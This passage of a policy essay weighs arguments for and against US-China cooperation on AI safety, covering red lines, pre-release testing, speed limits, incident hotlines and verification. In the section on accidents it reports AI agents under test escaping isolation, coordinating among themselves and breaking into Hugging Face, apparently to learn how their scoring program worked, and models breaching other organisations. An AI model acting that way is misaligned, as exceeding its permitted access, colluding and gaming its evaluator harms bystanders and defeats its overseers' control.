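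Knowledge therefore already flows in both directions, although the leading American laboratories may have had equally good methods that they did not publish. China could still gain more from a joint project, since its companies are behind. But Americans got DeepSeek's method without giving anything in return, so a joint project would have to offer them something that Chinese companies leave out of their papers. One example might be how to train a large model reliably on Huawei's chips, which Beijing would have its own reasons to keep secret.

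## The case for joint safety work and how opponents answer it

Most advocates of AI cooperation between the United States and China want both countries to accept the same limits, test models before release and publish research on keeping AI under control. They also want ways for each country to check that the other is keeping its promises. Hardly any of them are asking the two countries to build a model together.

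### What advocates ask for

Scientists from both countries have drawn up common demands at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in 2023. The signatories of the July 2025 statement from Shanghai included Geoffrey Hinton of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They wanted developers to show that a model is safe before deploying it, and governments to agree on verifiable red lines for AI. The group had suggested some red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. An American company could accept all of these demands without showing a Chinese company how it trains its models.

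Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. More than 1,200 had signed by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They fear that AI will soon do much of the work of developing its own successors, and that progress will then become too fast for anyone to control. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They left open when the tools should be used and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not call for a stop or a pause.

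Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wanted companies to start slowing down. Each company would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

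His third step could lead to three kinds of agreement, which The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists from easiest to hardest. The two countries might ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a "speed limit" on AI that develops better versions of itself.

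The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute in Washington, comes closest to asking the United States to give knowledge away. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat from AI;
- a regular working group on slowing development;
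- a joint declaration that the latest research on alignment (making AI do what its makers intend) and control should be public;
- a statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control.

The summit produced the telephone line and a date for further talks, but not the declaration on research, the proposal that conflicts most directly with Trump's argument. The institute wants American laboratories to publish this research even if China publishes nothing, because safer Chinese models would make everyone safer. It accepts that American companies may guard their other technology, but says that better alignment gives no country a long-term competitive advantage. A defender of Trump can answer that a half-year lead is itself a short-term advantage, and that alignment research often makes models more useful too.

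The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, supports international work on safety and co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Advocates mostly want coordination. Bucknall and colleagues say a leading country could, for example, give away a technique that reliably stops an AI from copying and improving itself without permission, provided the technique reveals nothing sensitive.

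A few people do propose joint development. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis outlined a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single, heavily guarded laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member countries would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. The laboratory would keep its secrets from outsiders, and its members would have no competing projects in which to use what their engineers learned. Trump's argument would no longer apply, because there would be no national lead to protect. But if China left after five years, its engineers would go home knowing everything the Americans knew, and the race would start again without an American lead. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to show that governments would agree to such a ban.

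### Accidents that cross borders

Advocates argue first that an AI that escapes its makers' control can do damage anywhere, so each country has an interest in how carefully the other works. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the program scoring their test worked. Later in July, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

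The incidents show that agents can leave a test and attack a bystander. This happened at two companies, so one laboratory's carelessness cannot fully explain it. The agents also did not need to be in the same country as their victims. But the July attacks don't show that the United States needs China's help, because they all started at American companies, which could strengthen their safeguards without it. An American could conclude that Congress should regulate OpenAI and Anthropic and that China is irrelevant.

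Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack give China more reason to worry about American laboratories than the United States has to worry about Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders think they have their own companies under control and most fear an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. It wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack and take questions. It also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who believes that the United States could influence China a great deal simply by honestly showing what it has observed. However, a detailed briefing would also reveal to China how capable the agents in the attack were.

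There is less evidence of danger from Chinese accidents. The accounts of the 2026 incidents describe no similar escape at a Chinese company, perhaps because Chinese agents are not yet capable enough, or because their makers have kept quiet. 80,000 Hours expects China to match the most worrying American models about six months after they appear, so by early 2027 a Chinese agent might be able to do what OpenAI's did. A capable agent will not necessarily escape, but if a Chinese company published the weights of a model with a tendency to escape, nobody could recall it.

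Opponents answer that keeping ahead is the better protection. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that American laboratories had to maintain their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports. A lead can help by giving defenders time to repair flaws. For example, an American model might find a flaw in hospital software in January that no Chinese model could find until July. A hospital that installs the repair by April is then safe from an attacker using a Chinese model to exploit that flaw. If the hospital takes until December, it is exposed for five months.

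However, Bessent was talking about people who use Chinese models as weapons. A lead doesn't stop an American agent from escaping, as one did in July while the United States was ahead. It doesn't stop a Chinese agent from escaping either, though American defenders with better models could probably limit the damage. A government could want both a lead and joint safety work, since they protect against partly different dangers. The accident argument can justify telling China about a particular safety method, but only if the method reduces the risk of a catastrophe enough to outweigh any help it gives China in the race.

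### Whether anyone can slow down alone

The advocates' second argument is that neither side can risk slowing down unless the other does too. Axios compares the American companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Bessent described the same problem between the two countries on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The advocates start from almost the same premise but conclude that the United States needs an agreement.

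His conclusion is stronger if China would sign an agreement and then cheat undetected. The open letter partly concedes the point, since it says the tools for slowing the field do not yet exist. How much this matters depends on what the two countries agree to. The table gives a rough assessment of the three possibilities in Amodei's third step.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | How the other side could check |
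|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Almost nothing, unless it wants such weapons | Poorly, because the work could take place in any laboratory |
| Tests before release | Some weeks or months for each model | Partly, because outsiders can test a model once it is available |
| Speed limit on self-improving AI | Possibly its place in the race | Hardly at all with present methods, because the work takes place on a company's own computers |

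A government can accept a ban it cannot verify if neither side has much to gain by breaking it. A speed limit on AI development is harder to accept because a country that secretly ignored it could gain a great deal. Amodei, quoted in The Times of Israel, tries to make such a limit easier to accept by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little. That is true if both sides slow down. But if only one does, the other could pull ahead quickly, because each improvement would help it make the next.

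China's record gives opponents some support. In September 2015, Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese attacks on American companies afterwards, although the decline had begun a year earlier. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was breaking the agreement. The promise may have had some effect for a while. Americans could find out that it had failed because companies notice when hackers get in, but they would have no such warning of a secret training run.

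Opponents also point to Chinese companies' behaviour. Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that Moonshot had sent nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude and passed off the answers as its own, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China called the recent American accusations groundless. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot deceived both a competitor and its own customers, but a company's deception is weak evidence about whether the Chinese government would keep a treaty.

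The distrust is mutual. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published two conditions that many observers took to be the government's: the two countries should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the Americans have largely met the second condition. State prosecutors are investigating OpenAI, and from January 2028 Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models. But the federal government's "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models is secret, so Chinese officials cannot read the rules that American companies follow.

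Amodei's embedded evaluators would solve only part of this. He compares them to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some. They can tell the American public whether Anthropic is keeping its word, but Beijing would have to trust American evaluators reporting on an American company. Beijing would find Chinese evaluators in San Francisco more convincing, but those evaluators would also see how the models are trained, which Trump wants to prevent.

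ChinaTalk questions the premise that Bessent and the advocates share. Chinese laboratories save time by following American ones closely, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. If copying and similar techniques save Chinese developers about six months, and American companies held back new models for an extra six months, the Chinese would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China.

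A limit on computing power would reduce the American lead more, but perhaps not eliminate it. Under the earlier formula for the value of a secret, American companies that gave up a quarter of their computing power would lose about two to three months of their lead. Giving up half could eliminate most or all of it. The formula probably understates the loss, because companies also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods. So the United States can probably slow down somewhat by itself, but it needs China's cooperation to slow down drastically.

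### Contact in a crisis and the talks in Geneva

Advocates also argue that regular contact can stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as an example of rivals reducing uncertainty. It allowed members to fly unarmed planes with agreed cameras and sensors over one another's territory, and the host country could inspect the plane beforehand. The flights let members check whether anyone was massing troops. The arrangement depended on both sides wanting it, and the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

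The Hugging Face attack shows both why contact would be useful and how it could fail. The agents struck between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials could have used a direct line to deny ordering the attack, but for about a week they could not have said who was behind it. The usefulness of an incident channel therefore depends on how well companies monitor their own agents.

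China has also not always taken American calls during a crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Chinese leaders may want time to settle their position before they talk, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

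Opponents of talks mainly object that China will use them to win concessions on chips. The best test of this is the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024, the only official meeting between the two countries devoted to AI during Biden's presidency. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, the foreign ministry official in charge of relations with North America, led the Chinese one. American officials told reporters beforehand that their restrictions on technology were not negotiable.

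The two governments published separate accounts, each omitting the other's complaint. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the two countries had compared their approaches to AI safety. It also said that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China. The Chinese foreign ministry described the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive. It said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and had sternly protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

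Opponents were right that China would bring up chips in Geneva, but its protest won no concessions, and the Biden administration tightened the chip controls again that December. In November the two presidents had agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, though published accounts do not show that the Geneva talks led to this. The talks seem to have done little harm and perhaps little good. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

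China has since found a better way to get concessions than AI talks. NDTV reports that Xi used China's control of rare earths, metals that go into missiles and drones, to make Trump retreat from tariffs of more than 100 percent. He also stopped an American rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under sanctions. Still, the worry that China would use AI talks to seek concessions has some basis. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, told the outlet that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and other "containment measures". China has also broken off safety talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

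So far in 2026, AI dialogue and chip restrictions have remained separate issues, since Xi accepted the dialogue without any announced easing of the restrictions. China seems willing to discuss accidents without concessions in return, but it would probably want some for limiting its own AI development.

### Bargaining from a lead

Others, between Trump and the advocates of open research, want the United States to cooperate with China while staying ahead of it. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Chhabra, who had led the Americans in Geneva, was working for Anthropic when he testified to a Senate committee in December 2025. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch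 up (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic would profit from a policy that holds back its Chinese competitors, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

Supporters of this position disagree about how long the lead will last. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly have to avoid squandering it. China Books Review's *Before parity* assumes that China will catch up and that the United States has only a short time to shape the rules. Washington can wait for a better offer if Anthropic is right, but if the lead is temporary, it should bargain soon, while it still has leverage. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* also expects China to develop advanced AI whatever the United States does, and thinks Trump's interest in making deals could help.

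China would benefit from an incident channel or better testing even if it never got another American chip, because it too would suffer from an accident. The United States can therefore keep its export controls and still reach such agreements. Mark Beall, who has discussed AI with Chinese officials and laboratory directors, argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, before the May summit, that Trump should negotiate from strength.

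A speed limit is harder to combine with permanent chip controls. Beall remarked in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI industry through trade to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat works only if Washington will lift the restrictions once China agrees. Amodei wants to keep them, which leaves him little to offer China in exchange for a speed limit. The United States cannot trade away its chip controls for Chinese restraint and also keep them to preserve its lead.

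The American lead raises a similar problem. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says he wants it to be "as large as possible" so that American companies have room to slow down. But slowing down uses up the lead and the bargaining power that comes with it. Qian suspects that Washington would never feel far enough ahead to begin. One way to widen the gap is to let AI speed up American research, but Amodei wants to slow that process.

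Besides inviting sabotage, a larger lead could provoke a wider conflict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a March 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan before it was too late if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when writing about China, that it will obey whichever government has it. Amodei does allow for both possibilities, because he expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI and fears Chinese military dominance if they keep it. But Bauschard's objection is still a reason not to assume that a larger American lead would by itself make anyone safer.

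The middle position therefore works for warnings and testing, and probably for bans on uses that neither government wants. Its supporters would have to choose between keeping the American lead and reaching an agreement only if they wanted China to slow down too. They could postpone that choice by letting American companies slow down slightly on their own, as ChinaTalk suggests, while engineers work on ways to check what the other side is doing.
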